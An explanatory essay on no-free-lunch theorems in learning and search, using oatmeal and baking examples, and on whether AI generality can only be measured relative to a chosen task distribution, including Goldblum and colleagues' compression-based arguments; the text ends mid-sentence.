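# No-free-lunch theorems and whether an AI system is general only relative to a chosen set of tasks

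## What it means to call a learner or a system general

No-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results about learning from data. The best-known one, published by David Wolpert in the 1990s, is that all learning methods perform equally well on average when every logically possible problem counts equally. Some researchers conclude that a general-purpose system is therefore impossible and that the concept of general intelligence must be abandoned too, as Hernández-Orallo (2019) explains in *AI Generality and Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns*. A milder conclusion is that a system can be general, but only relative to a set of tasks. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defends this view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for an AI system with roughly the breadth of a human mind. He argues that calling a system general means nothing until someone specifies which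 tasks count and how much. Whether either conclusion follows depends a good deal on what "general" describes.

### Basic terms

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses bowls of oatmeal as an example, which is simple enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or not, and the task is to predict which before eating.

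A *task* is a problem together with a way of scoring performance on it. Here the problem is to label the bowls, and a natural score is the share labelled correctly. A *learner* is a procedure that turns data into predictions or behaviour. The eater tries six of the eight kinds, gives the learner the six verdicts, and gets back a rule that labels all eight. That rule is the *trained system*. It is distinct from the learner, which would produce a different rule from a neighbour's verdicts.

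Now suppose that all six bowls were bad. Each of the two untried kinds could be bad or tasty, so four complete rules agree with the six verdicts, and the learner has to return one of them. One learner continues the pattern and labels both untried kinds bad. Another labels both tasty, like a gambler who thinks a win is due after a run of losses. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one continuation of the data over others that fit the data equally well. It can't come from the six verdicts, because all four rules fit them.

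One way to write down such a bias is as a *prior*, a set of weights on the possible problems, fixed before any data come in. Eight kinds of bowl allow 2⁸ = 256 possible labellings. An eater who is sure that smell decides everything puts nearly all the weight on the one labelling in which the reeking bowls are bad and the rest are tasty. An eater who wants to assume nothing might give each labelling the same weight, 1/256. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that an even prior leaves the learner with no information about cases it has not seen. After the eater has tried six kinds of bowl and found them all bad, the four labellings that fit the data still have equal weight, so each untried kind is still as likely to be tasty as bad.

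A *task distribution* is a set of tasks, each with a weight, where the weights add up to one. It can have the same mathematical form as a prior, but a prior encodes the learner's assumptions, while a task distribution describes the problems that the learner faces or the ones that an evaluator has decided to count. The *uniform distribution* gives every logically possible problem the same weight, so an implausible world, such as one in which only cold, dull, reeking oatmeal is tasty, counts as much as any other.

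### A score for generality

Once someone has chosen a task distribution, the simplest score for generality is a weighted average:

$$G(A) = \sum_{t} w(t)\,P(A,t)$$

Here $w(t)$ is the weight of task $t$, and $P(A,t)$ is the performance of system $A$ on that task, from 0 to 1. Majumdar defines generality this way, as does *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025). Majumdar also fixes a budget of computation, memory, time and other resources, because a system that gets a second per question can't be fairly compared with one that gets a year.

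One hypothetical system is a chess engine that plays perfectly and can do nothing else. Another is an all-rounder that plays average chess, translates letters well and forecasts rain adequately.

| System | Chess | Translation | Rain | G with weights 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | G with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess engine | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| All-rounder | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

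With equal weights, the all-rounder scores nearly twice as high for generality as the engine. If chess gets four fifths of the weight, the engine scores well above the all-rounder, though neither system has changed. When translation and rain share the remaining weight equally, the engine ranks higher once chess gets more than about 0.58 of the total.

Even with equal weights, somebody has to decide where one task ends and the next begins. If chess is split into openings, middlegames and endgames, and both systems are exactly as good at each part as they were at the whole, there are now five tasks with a weight of 1/5 each. Chess carries 0.6 of the total, and the engine leads by 0.60 to 0.58. In philosophy, the same problem arises for the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. According to the Stanford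 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, critics have objected since the nineteenth century that the rule gives inconsistent answers, because there is more than one way to divide the alternatives.

Changing the weights can reverse the order of two systems unless one *dominates* the other, meaning it does at least as well on every task in the set and better on at least one. The chess engine and the all-rounder each do better than the other on some task, so neither dominates.

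An average also doesn't show which tasks a system does well on. Hernández-Orallo warns that an agent can beat the state of the art on a large benchmark by specialising in one group of tasks, with no improvement on the rest. Majumdar's second score guards against this. It is the highest level of performance that a system reaches on all but a small share δ of the tasks, counted by weight. With equal weights and δ = 0.1, the chess engine gets 0 and the all-rounder gets 0.5, which seems right. But the protection depends on the weights. If chess has a weight of 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the engine gets a perfect 1.0 while the all-rounder stays at 0.5.

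Two systems can have the same average score even though one fails on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, and an evaluator would surely want to know which is which. Dhar and colleagues therefore look at how performance changes with difficulty, and propose measuring generality by how tightly a system's successes cluster along the difficulty scale. Oddly, their formula rates a system that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing beyond as *less* general than one that stops at difficulty 1, because the first system's successes cover a wider range. Hernández-Orallo describes a related problem. If being general means getting similar results everywhere, then a system that fails at everything is completely general. People who ask for a general system presumably also want it to perform well, and the plain weighted average does at least reward that.

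### Three properties that share a name

A high G means that a trained system can do many tasks now, which is probably what most people mean when they call a chatbot general. But researchers also call a learner general when it can *learn* many tasks, given suitable data for each, which is a different property. For example, deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards, reached high scores across a large collection of Atari games. Yet Hernández-Orallo observes that the resulting systems had to relearn from scratch when a game changed slightly. So the learner was fairly general, at least across Atari games, but the systems it produced were narrow.

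Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a scope of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much practice it got. Chollet treats skill as the output of that process rather than as intelligence itself, because with unlimited practice or unlimited built-in knowledge, a developer can produce high skill at any number of tasks in a system that barely generalises. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, Eric Drexler similarly complained that standard definitions of superintelligence "conflate learning with competence".

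The distinction between a learner and a trained system blurs when the system keeps learning. A chatbot that picks up the rules of an invented card game during a conversation is a trained system acting as a learner. The number of tasks it can already do may differ from the number it could learn.

The most demanding use of "general" is for a system that is the best possible at all tasks, or that can solve any problem. Majumdar argues that either no such system can exist or the label means little. "Any problem" includes problems that no program can solve, such as determining for every program whether it will ever stop running (the halting problem). If we narrow the class of problems until a system can master it, "universal problem solver" means only that the system is competent within that class. This argument relies on the theory of computation and doesn't need a no-free-lunch theorem.

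The no-free-lunch theorems are about learners, specifically their *off-training-set error*, which is their error on inputs that were not among their training examples. In the oatmeal case, those inputs are the two untried bowls. Sterkenburg and Grünwald extract a version that doesn't average over problems. In this version, every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another such learner does well. That rules out a learner that is best at everything, but a learner could still be good at a very long list of tasks, including every task that anyone cares about.

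The theorems have even less to do with what a trained system can do now. An evaluator can test whether it translates letters and forecasts rain. The theorems become relevant again when the evaluator uses the test results to draw conclusions about tasks outside the test, because that is another inference from seen cases to unseen ones.

### Hume's problem of induction

Hume questioned this kind of inference in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), asking what entitles anyone to expect that the next piece of bread will nourish them because earlier pieces did. Logic alone can't justify the expectation, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature will change, or that the sun will not rise tomorrow. Experience can't justify it either, because arguing that the future will resemble the past because it has done so until now assumes what it is meant to prove.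 Hume still thought that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience, but he attributed such inferences to custom, not reasoning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see the no-free-lunch theorems as versions of Hume's point about logic: mathematics alone can't show that a given learner will do well on what it has not seen, since there are possible situations in which it does not. They add that the sceptical conclusion, that nobody has *any* good grounds for preferring one learner to another, also requires Hume's charge that arguments from experience are circular.

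### Why the distinction has practical weight

Some proposals for governing AI would let developers build superhuman specialist systems but stop them from building general systems of comparable power. The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets out one such proposal in "Engineering the future", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*. He wants to prevent the development of systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, while allowing what he calls "Tool AI". His proposal would allow a bot that bids in auctions, because it is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. It would also allow AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, because it is extremely capable but narrow and easy to control. He thinks humanity would lose surprisingly little this way. In medicine, for example, he argues that biologists and chemists need powerful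 tools, but not general ones. Dhar and colleagues are less keen on specialist systems, which they describe as often brittle and difficult to maintain across varied uses.

Enforcing such a rule would require a way to tell permitted systems from forbidden ones. AlphaGo is easy to classify because it scores zero on almost every task a person would think to list. Systems in the middle are harder, and Aguirre himself says that there are many architectures between totally narrow and fully general. A drug-discovery system that reads papers, designs molecules, writes analysis code and plans experiments might look like a specialist when judged on ordinary office tasks, but it would look very general when judged on laboratory tasks. Regulators already face a version of this problem, since the European Union's AI Act makes legal duties depend on whether a model displays "significant generality".

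Aguirre also likes the idea of combining AI components with ordinary software into systems that are highly general and highly capable but under strict human control. No single component would be close to AGI. An inspector who scored each component separately might pass them all as narrow, while one who scored the whole system would not pass it as narrow. The inspectors could disagree even if they used the same tasks and weights, because one would be scoring the components and the other the system built from them.

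## Wolpert's theorem that all learners tie when every problem counts equally

The proof works by counting, which an example from Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrates. Each morning, someone tries to predict whether their oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), using only the results of previous mornings. Three days allow 2³ = 8 histories, from TTT to NNN. A prediction rule needs a forecast for every record the person might have so far. The record is empty on the first morning, T or N on the second, and TT, TN, NT or NN on the third. Each of these seven records allows two forecasts, so there are 2⁷ = 128 rules.

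The table shows how many wrong forecasts three of these rules make in each history. "Same as yesterday" and "opposite of yesterday" both forecast a tasty bowl on the first morning, since there is no previous day.

| History | Always tasty | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
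| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Every column contains one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3, and so would the columns for the other 125 rules. Each rule therefore has an error of 0 in one history, 1/3 in three histories, 2/3 in another three and 1 in the last. Its average error is 1/2, the same as tossing a coin would give.

This is because we can work out the whole history if we know the rule and the days on which it was right. The rule's first forecast is always the same, so a hit or a miss on day one tells us how the first bowl tasted. That determines the second forecast, so the second hit or miss tells us how the second bowl tasted, and so on. The eight patterns of hits and misses therefore match up one to one with the eight histories. One pattern has no misses, three have one, three have two and one has three. These counts are the same for every rule, though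 which history goes with which pattern depends on the rule.

### The general statement

The argument for learning from examples is even shorter. Suppose there are *n* possible inputs, each with one of two labels, so that 2ⁿ labellings are possible. (In the earlier example with temperature, colour and smell, *n* was 8 and there were 256.) A learner sees the labels of *m* inputs, which leaves 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ labellings that fit the data. Now pick any unseen input. Exactly half of the remaining labellings call it tasty, because flipping the label of that one input turns any labelling that fits the data into another that fits equally well. Whatever the learner predicts for this input, it is wrong in half of the labellings. The same goes for every other unseen input, so

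$$\frac{1}{2^{\,n-m}}\sum_{f\ \text{fits the data}} \text{error of the learner on unseen inputs under } f \;=\; \frac{1}{2}$$

This holds for every set of labels the learner might have seen, so the average error over all 2ⁿ labellings is also 1/2. With *r* possible labels instead of two, the same reasoning gives an average error of 1 − 1/*r*.

The result doesn't depend on how much data the learner has. Averaged over all labellings, a learner that has seen 999 out of 1,000 inputs does as badly on the last one as a learner that has seen none.

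Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, also shows that for any two learners A and B, A has the lower off-training-set error on as many problems as B does. When there are only two possible labels, each labelling that fits the data and on which A beats B can be paired with another, made by flipping the labels of the unseen inputs on which the learners disagree. The new labelling still fits the data, and B beats A on it by the same margin.

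Wolpert had circulated earlier versions since 1992, and he credits the name "no free lunch" to the computer scientist David Haussler. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, presented the result as a conservation law, in which any better-than-chance performance in some situations is balanced by an equal amount of worse-than-chance performance in others.

The original theorem also allows for noise. The same kind of bowl might be tasty on 70% of mornings, so a problem gives each kind of bowl a probability of being tasty instead of a fixed label. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that learners still tie because for every problem in which a prediction has a 0.3 chance of being wrong, there is another in which the chance is 0.7. Wolpert and Schaffer also don't need to assume that all kinds of bowl turn up equally often, only that the labels vary uniformly.

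Two other conditions do matter, and the first is how predictions are scored. In a working paper, Wolpert notes that the ties hold when each prediction is scored simply as right or wrong, but learners can differ under other scores, such as squared error. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability that the bowl is tasty, and the penalty is the square of the gap between that probability and the outcome. Always forecasting 1/2 gives a penalty of 1/4 every time, while always being certain gives a penalty of 0 or 1, which averages 1/2 when both outcomes are equally common. The cautious forecaster does better, but only by hedging. The data don't help, since under uniform weights 1/2 remains the best forecast whatever the earlier bowls were like.

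The other condition is that only errors on unseen inputs count. If the eater in the eight-bowl example also had to label the six kinds already tried, a learner that remembers the verdicts would have an average error of 1/8 over all eight kinds, and one that ignores them would have 1/2. Most of learning theory counts errors on all inputs, seen and unseen. Wolpert considers error on unseen inputs alone, called off-training-set error, the more natural measure of generalisation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald are less sure when labels are noisy, because a learner then still has something to learn about the inputs it has seen.

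Wolpert (2020) argues in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that the choice of measure can still matter when new inputs will hardly ever be exact repeats, as with photographs. The usual mathematical guarantees hold the true labelling fixed and average over the training sets that a learner might have received, but a user knows the training set and not the labelling. Using such a guarantee to choose between two learners on unseen inputs therefore requires an assumption about which labellings are likely, however large the set of inputs is.

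### The version for search

In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready published a companion theorem about *search*, also called optimisation. A search algorithm chooses which inputs to try in order to find one with a good value, whereas a learner predicts labels from examples. A baker who tries different oven settings to get a better loaf is running a search algorithm. Igel and Toussaint (2004) set out the theorem's conditions in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*. The algorithm knows only which settings it has tried and how each loaf scored, it never tries a setting twice, and its performance depends only on the sequence of scores it obtains. Under these conditions, all search algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible functions from settings to scores.

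The proof is almost the same as for the three breakfasts. An algorithm always tries the same setting first, so the first score fixes the function's value there. That score also determines which setting the algorithm tries next, the second score fixes the value there, and so on. After *m* tries, a given sequence of scores has fixed the function at *m* settings and left it free everywhere else, so the same number of functions produce that sequence for every algorithm. The rule against repeating a setting, like the exclusion of training examples in the learning version, stops an algorithm from getting credit for values it has already been given.

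It follows that an algorithm looking for low values by always moving downhill does no better, on average, than one that always moves uphill. It is also possible to calculate how long a search takes. Igel and Toussaint give the average number of tries before the first success as

$$\frac{|X|+1}{n+1}$$

where |*X*| is the number of settings and *n* is now the number of good ones. If one oven setting out of 100 is good, the baker needs 50.5 tries on average, and if four are good, 20.2 tries. No method of choosing the next setting can improve on these figures as long as the good settings are equally likely to be anywhere.

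### The worst-case version

Many students learn the theorem from *Understanding Machine Learning*, a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), which gives a version that doesn't average over problems. In this version, every learner fails on some problem where another succeeds. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe it as a contest with an adversary who knows how the learner works and then chooses the labelling.

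The proof uses random labels as an intermediate step, which Sutherland's lecture notes *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch* (2024) explain in detail. Each of 2*m* equally likely inputs is labelled by a coin toss, and the learner receives *m* examples. At least half of the inputs remain unseen, so a new test input is unseen with probability at least 1/2. If it is unseen, the learner has a 1/2 chance of getting it wrong. Even a learner with a perfect memory therefore has an expected error of at least 1/4, averaged over the coin tosses. Some particular labelling must give an expected error at least as high as this average, and the adversary picks that labelling. A different learner, which returns this labelling whatever data it receives, makes no mistakes on it.

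The textbook's bound, an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, follows from the previous step, which showed that the average error is at least 1/4. If the error reached 1/8 with probability less than 1/7, the average would be below 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4, even if the error were 1 in all of those cases. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, has since written a version of the proof that a computer can check.

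The problem on which a learner fails depends on both the learner and the amount of data. Sutherland points out that there may be no single problem on which a learner fails no matter how much data it gets. With more examples, it could learn the problem it had failed on, and the adversary would have to choose another.

The adversary must also be free to choose any labels. Suppose that oatmeal is tasty exactly when it is cooler than some unknown temperature. There are infinitely many possible labellings, one for each temperature, but the adversary can't label a warm bowl tasty and a cooler one bad. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that a learner that picks any threshold consistent with its examples needs at most ln(2/δ)/ε examples to reduce its error to ε with probability 1 − δ, if the test bowls come from the same source as the training bowls. For an error of 10% with 95% confidence, 37 bowls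 are enough.

The three versions differ in what the algorithm has to do, how problems count and what follows:

| Version | What the algorithm does | How problems count | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wolpert and Schaffer | Predicts labels of unseen inputs | Uniform average | All learners have the same average error |
| Wolpert and Macready | Chooses which inputs to try | Uniform average | All search algorithms perform equally well on average |
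| Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David | Predicts labels of seen and unseen inputs | Only the worst problem for a given learner matters | Every learner fails somewhere that another succeeds |

There may be no perfect universal learner even if learners don't all tie. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by the philosopher Gordon Belot about predicting endless sequences of outcomes. Belot shows that for any computable prediction method, another computable method succeeds wherever the first does and in further cases too. So there is no best method, even though some are strictly better than others.

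### Performance as alignment with the problems

For Wolpert the ties are a special case of a formula that applies to any task distribution. In his 2020 account of search, Wolpert writes the probability of each level of performance as a sum over functions. Averaging over the levels gives the simpler formula

$$\text{expected performance of } A=\sum_{f} P(f)\,\Phi(A,f)$$

where *P*(*f*) is the probability of meeting the function *f* and Φ(*A*,*f*) is how well algorithm *A* does on it. Mathematicians call a sum of this kind an *inner product*. It takes two lists of numbers, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. The list of probabilities describes the world and contains nothing about the algorithm. The list of performances describes the algorithm and contains nothing about how common each problem is. An algorithm does well when its high scores fall on the problems with high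 probabilities, which Wolpert calls being *aligned* with the distribution.

In the breakfast example, suppose the cook is consistent, so that TTT and NNN each have probability 1/4 and the other six histories each have 1/12. Weighting the table's unchanged columns by these probabilities gives "same as yesterday" an expected error of 39%, "always tasty" 50% and "opposite of yesterday" 61%.

For learners, the formula has an extra part. Given training data *d*, Wolpert writes the probability of an off-training-set cost *c* as

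$$P(c\mid d)=\int\!\!\int P(h\mid d)\,P(f\mid d)\,M_{c,d}(f,h)\,df\,dh$$

Here *P*(*h*|*d*) is the chance that the learner returns the rule *h* given the data *d*, *P*(*f*|*d*) is the chance that *f* is the true relationship given the same data, and *M* indicates whether *h* and *f* together lead to the cost *c*. The learner's designer controls only *P*(*h*|*d*). Given the data, good performance still depends on how well the learner matches the world.

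Wolpert's example of a good match is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Researchers have spent thousands of person-years on it, and he presumes that the resulting algorithms fit the kinds of routes that interest them, though nobody has written down how those routes are distributed.

Wolpert's formula for search has the same form as the generality score, *G*, that Majumdar and others use. In *G* an evaluator chooses the weights, whereas in Wolpert's formula they are the probabilities of the problems an algorithm will be run on. The no-free-lunch theorem adds that every algorithm's performance list has the same total over the complete set of functions. In the breakfast table, each column adds up to 12 wrong forecasts. No rule there can dominate another, because it would need a lower total.

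That restriction disappears when the list of tasks is shorter. In the earlier example, the chess engine and the all-rounder had totals of 1.0 and 1.9 over three tasks, and the theorem allows a third system to beat both at all three. That system would have to do worse on some other functions, but those may be functions that nobody will ever encounter.

### When ties survive without uniform weights

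Search algorithms tie when all functions have equal weight, but they can also tie when some functions are impossible. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that if the possible functions are equally likely, all search algorithms tie if and only if the set of possible functions is *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling which inputs get which values in any function in the set gives a function that is also in the set.

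Igel and Toussaint illustrate this with four inputs, which here can be the four combinations of a low or high oven temperature and a short or long baking time. Suppose that exactly one combination makes good bread. It could be any of the four, which gives a set of four functions. Shuffling the combinations always produces a function in the set, so the set is closed and every order of trying them is as good as any other. Now add a fifth function, under which both low-temperature combinations are good. Shuffling this one can produce a function under which both short baking times are good, which isn't in the set. The orders no longer tie, because a baker who starts at a low temperature succeeds on the first try under two of the five functions, while one who starts at a high temperature succeeds under only one.

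Closed sets are rare. With two possible values, four inputs allow 65,535 non-empty sets of functions, and Igel and Toussaint's formula implies that just 31 are closed. With eight inputs, 511 of about 10⁷⁷ sets are closed.

This comparison assumes that somebody picks a set of functions at random, which isn't how real problems arise. Igel and Toussaint raise the possibility that the closed sets are the ones that matter. They answer that practical problems usually define which inputs are neighbours and limit how much values change between them. If the best oven setting is never right next to the worst one, the set of possible functions isn't closed, because some shuffle would put them side by side. Limiting the number of local low points, meaning inputs that score lower than all their neighbours, has the same effect if it rules out the most rugged functions.

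They also extend the condition to unequal weights. Two functions belong to the same group if they take the same values the same number of times. For example, all functions with exactly one good setting belong to the same group. Search algorithms tie if and only if functions in the same group have equal weight, though weights may differ greatly between groups. A baker could be 90% sure that exactly one setting is good, which is far from a uniform distribution, and still have no reason to try any setting before another.

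This condition is specific to search. If exactly one of the eight kinds of oatmeal is tasty, and each is equally likely to be the one, every way of *searching* for it takes 4.5 tastings on average. But a learner that labels every untried kind as bad will make at most one mistake, while one that labels them all as tasty will be wrong about nearly all of them. For learners to tie on predictions, the weights must also treat the labels alike. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* (Rao and colleagues, 1995) works out conditions of this kind. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, the ties extend to some non-uniform distributions, as long as these keep a certain symmetry.

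In *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result Does Not Hold*, Streeter (2003) looks at the length of the program needed to calculate a function. If a search covers all 500-byte strings and each has a 4-byte score, a table of every score would take 2⁴⁰⁰⁵ bits, far more than any computer could store. The functions people actually search can be calculated by programs of perhaps tens of megabytes. Streeter therefore considers the set of functions that some program of at most *k* bits can calculate, and proves that this set isn't closed under permutation for a huge range of *k*.

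The proof is again by counting. Some very short programs compute functions whose values are spread evenly over the inputs, such as the remainder after division by a fixed number. Shuffling the inputs of such a function gives very many different functions. There are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ programs of at most *k* bits, so if there are more shuffled versions than that, some have no program that short and fall outside the set.

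For inputs of 32 bytes and scores of 1 byte, the argument works for any limit on program length up to 9.26 × 10⁷⁷ bits, which Streeter compares with an estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe. This maximum is also roughly the size of the complete table of scores. So almost any limit breaks the exact tie, including limits so loose that they exclude few functions. Breaking the tie is therefore a weak result, as Streeter acknowledges. It means that some algorithm beats some other algorithm by some measure of performance, which may not be one that anyone would use. He doesn't show that any algorithm beats random search.

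Streeter's other class gives more weight to functions with shorter programs, and the ties fail for a similar reason. A function with a program of *k* bits gets a weight of at least 2⁻ᵏ, and at most 2ᵏ functions can have that much weight because the total can't exceed one. If the function has more than 2ᵏ shuffled versions, they can't all have the same weight. A short description alone doesn't break a tie, though. A function with one good setting and the rest bad is very simple to describe, but the set of all such functions is closed under permutation.

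Perhaps Streeter's most useful result is a restatement of the condition. Search algorithms tie exactly when, whatever they have observed so far, all untried inputs have the same chance of producing any given value. If a thousand samples from one region average 0.7 and a thousand from another average 0.3, someone who accepts the condition has to treat the difference as a coincidence and have no preference about where to look next. Few people would accept this for an actual oven. But expected performance changes only slightly when the weights change slightly, so all search algorithms would still be nearly equal in a world that came close to meeting the condition. How far real problems are from meeting it depends on how much structure they share, which is partly an empirical question.

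### The dispute over the uniform assumption

Giving every problem the same weight assumes quite a lot, though it can look neutral. If there are 1,000 kinds of oatmeal and every way of labelling them tasty or not is equally likely, then before tasting any, the eater must be more than 99.8% sure that between 45% and 55% of the kinds are tasty. Uniform weights also make experience useless. George Boole noticed in 1854 that if each ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, independently of the rest, past draws are no guide to future ones.

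Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the uniform distribution amounts to explicitly assuming that learning is impossible. It is not very surprising or significant that all learners are equally good when nothing can be learned. Rao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion a year before Wolpert's 1996 paper. They accepted Schaffer's conservation law as true but thought it relevant only in a uniformly random universe.

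Wolpert replies that he never advocated the uniform distribution. He describes it as a tool for proving results about non-uniform distributions and for comparing algorithms without assuming any distribution. He had already denied in his 1996 paper that all algorithms are equivalent in practice. The paper is about what one can prove about a learner without assuming anything about the problems it will face.

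That defence seems fair, but the 1996 paper also contains a stronger argument, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald criticise. Wolpert grants that some other task distribution might favour learner A, but replies that yet another would favour B. He then averages over all possible task distributions, weighting them equally. By symmetry, every problem has the same average weight, so the average is again the uniform distribution and the learners tie. Wolpert took this to show that uniform weights are the average case, not a strange exception.

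But averaging evenly over distributions is itself a uniform assumption, and a critic can again ask what justifies it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also question what a probability distribution over possible worlds means. If it describes someone's degrees of belief, uniform weights rest on the principle of indifference, which they say philosophers and statisticians have long abandoned as an objective starting point. If it describes physical chances, as Wolpert seems to intend, they see no reason to think such chances exist, let alone that they are uniform.

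The two sides also disagree about who has to justify what. Wolpert puts the burden on the user of a learner, who has to show that the real distribution suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that earlier critics gave away too much by accepting this burden and trying to argue that the real distribution isn't uniform. In their view, anyone who claims that all learners are equivalent should first defend the weights behind the claim. This seems right for the claim of equivalence. Someone who recommends a particular learner is also making a claim, though, and Wolpert can reasonably ask for its basis. (Sterkenburg and Grünwald's own proposal is to justify learners relative to a model that the user supplies.)

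Wolpert is right to add that a non-uniform distribution doesn't, by itself, favour any particular algorithm. Suppose the cook of the three breakfasts is erratic, so that TNT and NTN each have a probability of 1/4 and the other six histories have 1/12 each. These weights are as uneven as the consistent cook's, but "opposite of yesterday" now has an expected error of 39%, and "same as yesterday" has 61%. An eater who knows only that the cook has habits can't choose between the two rules. The eater needs to know which habits the cook has, or at least which are more likely, and can't learn this by counting histories.

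## Goldblum and colleagues' test of whether real problems share structure

A learner only needs to do well on the problems people actually face. If those problems have something in common, one learner might exploit it and do well on most of them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) give the best-developed version of this reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They argue that real datasets are simple in a mathematically definable sense, and that neural networks are biased toward solutions that are simple in the same sense. They ran their experiments in 2023 on models that are now very old, so the results are useful evidence about learning but limited evidence of what current systems can do.

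### Kolmogorov complexity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs it. A string of a million 1s has low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. For a record of a million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the record itself. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every piece of data, but the length of a compressed file plus the length of the program that decompresses it is an upper limit.

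Almost all strings are incompressible, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ programs of at most *n* − 10 bits. So fewer than one string in 512 can be shortened by 10 bits or more, and fewer than one in 10²⁹ by 100 bits or more. The uniform distribution in Wolpert's theorem therefore puts nearly all its probability on labellings that have no short description.

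Real data compress far better than data drawn uniformly at random. Goldblum and colleagues used bzip2, an ordinary compression program, to shrink a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 MB and a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 GB. If every dataset of the same size were equally likely, the chance of compressing the reviews this well would be less than one in 10 to the power of 1.29 billion. This rules out the uniform distribution, but hardly anyone believed in it, so a comparison with shuffled versions of the same data is more informative. The shuffled versions compressed to 837 MB and 9.69 GB, so the original order more than halved the compressed size of the text but reduced that of the speech by only 14%.

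### A no-free-lunch theorem about compression

The reviews and recordings are inputs, but supervised learning predicts labels. Goldblum and colleagues measure the complexity of labels by turning a classifier into a compression program. The classifier gives each possible label a probability *p*, and encoding that label takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so likely labels get short codes.

Suppose 50,000 images fall evenly into ten classes. A plain list of the labels takes about 166,000 bits. If a classifier gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, its predictions can be used to compress the list to about 7,600 bits. Anyone decoding the list also needs the classifier, though, so the method saves space only if the classifier can be described in less than about 158,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes.

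Neural networks are normally far bigger than that. Goldblum and colleagues got round this by computing all of a network's parameters from between 250 and 5,000 adjustable numbers, which they also rounded. The code for the network and the decoder added about 2.5 kilobytes. This method compressed the labels of most of the tables they tried, and of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. They had first made the classes in the tables equally common, so the saving there can't come from one label being more frequent than the others.

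The same idea gives them a new no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose that *n* labels are drawn uniformly at random from *C* classes. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier *p* satisfies

$$\frac{\ln C-\text{CE}(p)}{\ln 2}\;\le\;\frac{B(p)+\log_2(1/\delta)+c}{n}$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Giving all *C* classes the same probability results in a cross-entropy of ln *C*, so the left side is the number of bits per label that the classifier saves compared with guessing. *B*(*p*), the number of bits needed to describe the classifier, equals *K*(*p*) + 2 log₂ *K*(*p*), where *K*(*p*) is the classifier's Kolmogorov complexity. The constant *c* depends on the programming language.

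The proof combines the two previous steps. A short classifier with a low cross-entropy would compress the labels, but random labels are almost never compressible, so such a classifier almost never exists. For example, with 10 million random labels in two classes and a 100,000-bit classifier, the cross-entropy is at least about 99% of what guessing would give.

Wolpert's theorem is about unseen inputs, whereas this one is about the data the classifier was fitted to. Even someone who has seen all the labels can't find a short classifier that fits them, but a long one can fit them. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave training images random labels. Standard networks still fitted the labels almost perfectly, but did badly on new images. The theorem allows this, because a large network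 has enough room to store the labels.

### Whether neural networks prefer simple solutions

If real labels are simple, a learner that prefers simple solutions has an advantage. In neural networks, this preference is called *simplicity bias*. Goldblum and colleagues looked for it first in convolutional networks, which are designed to find patterns among neighbouring pixels in images. They took tables of data on topics such as flight delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per feature. Neighbouring pixels in these images have no special connection, so the network's design should not help.

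The networks performed well anyway. Goldblum and colleagues explain this with a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for a network *h* trained on *n* examples:

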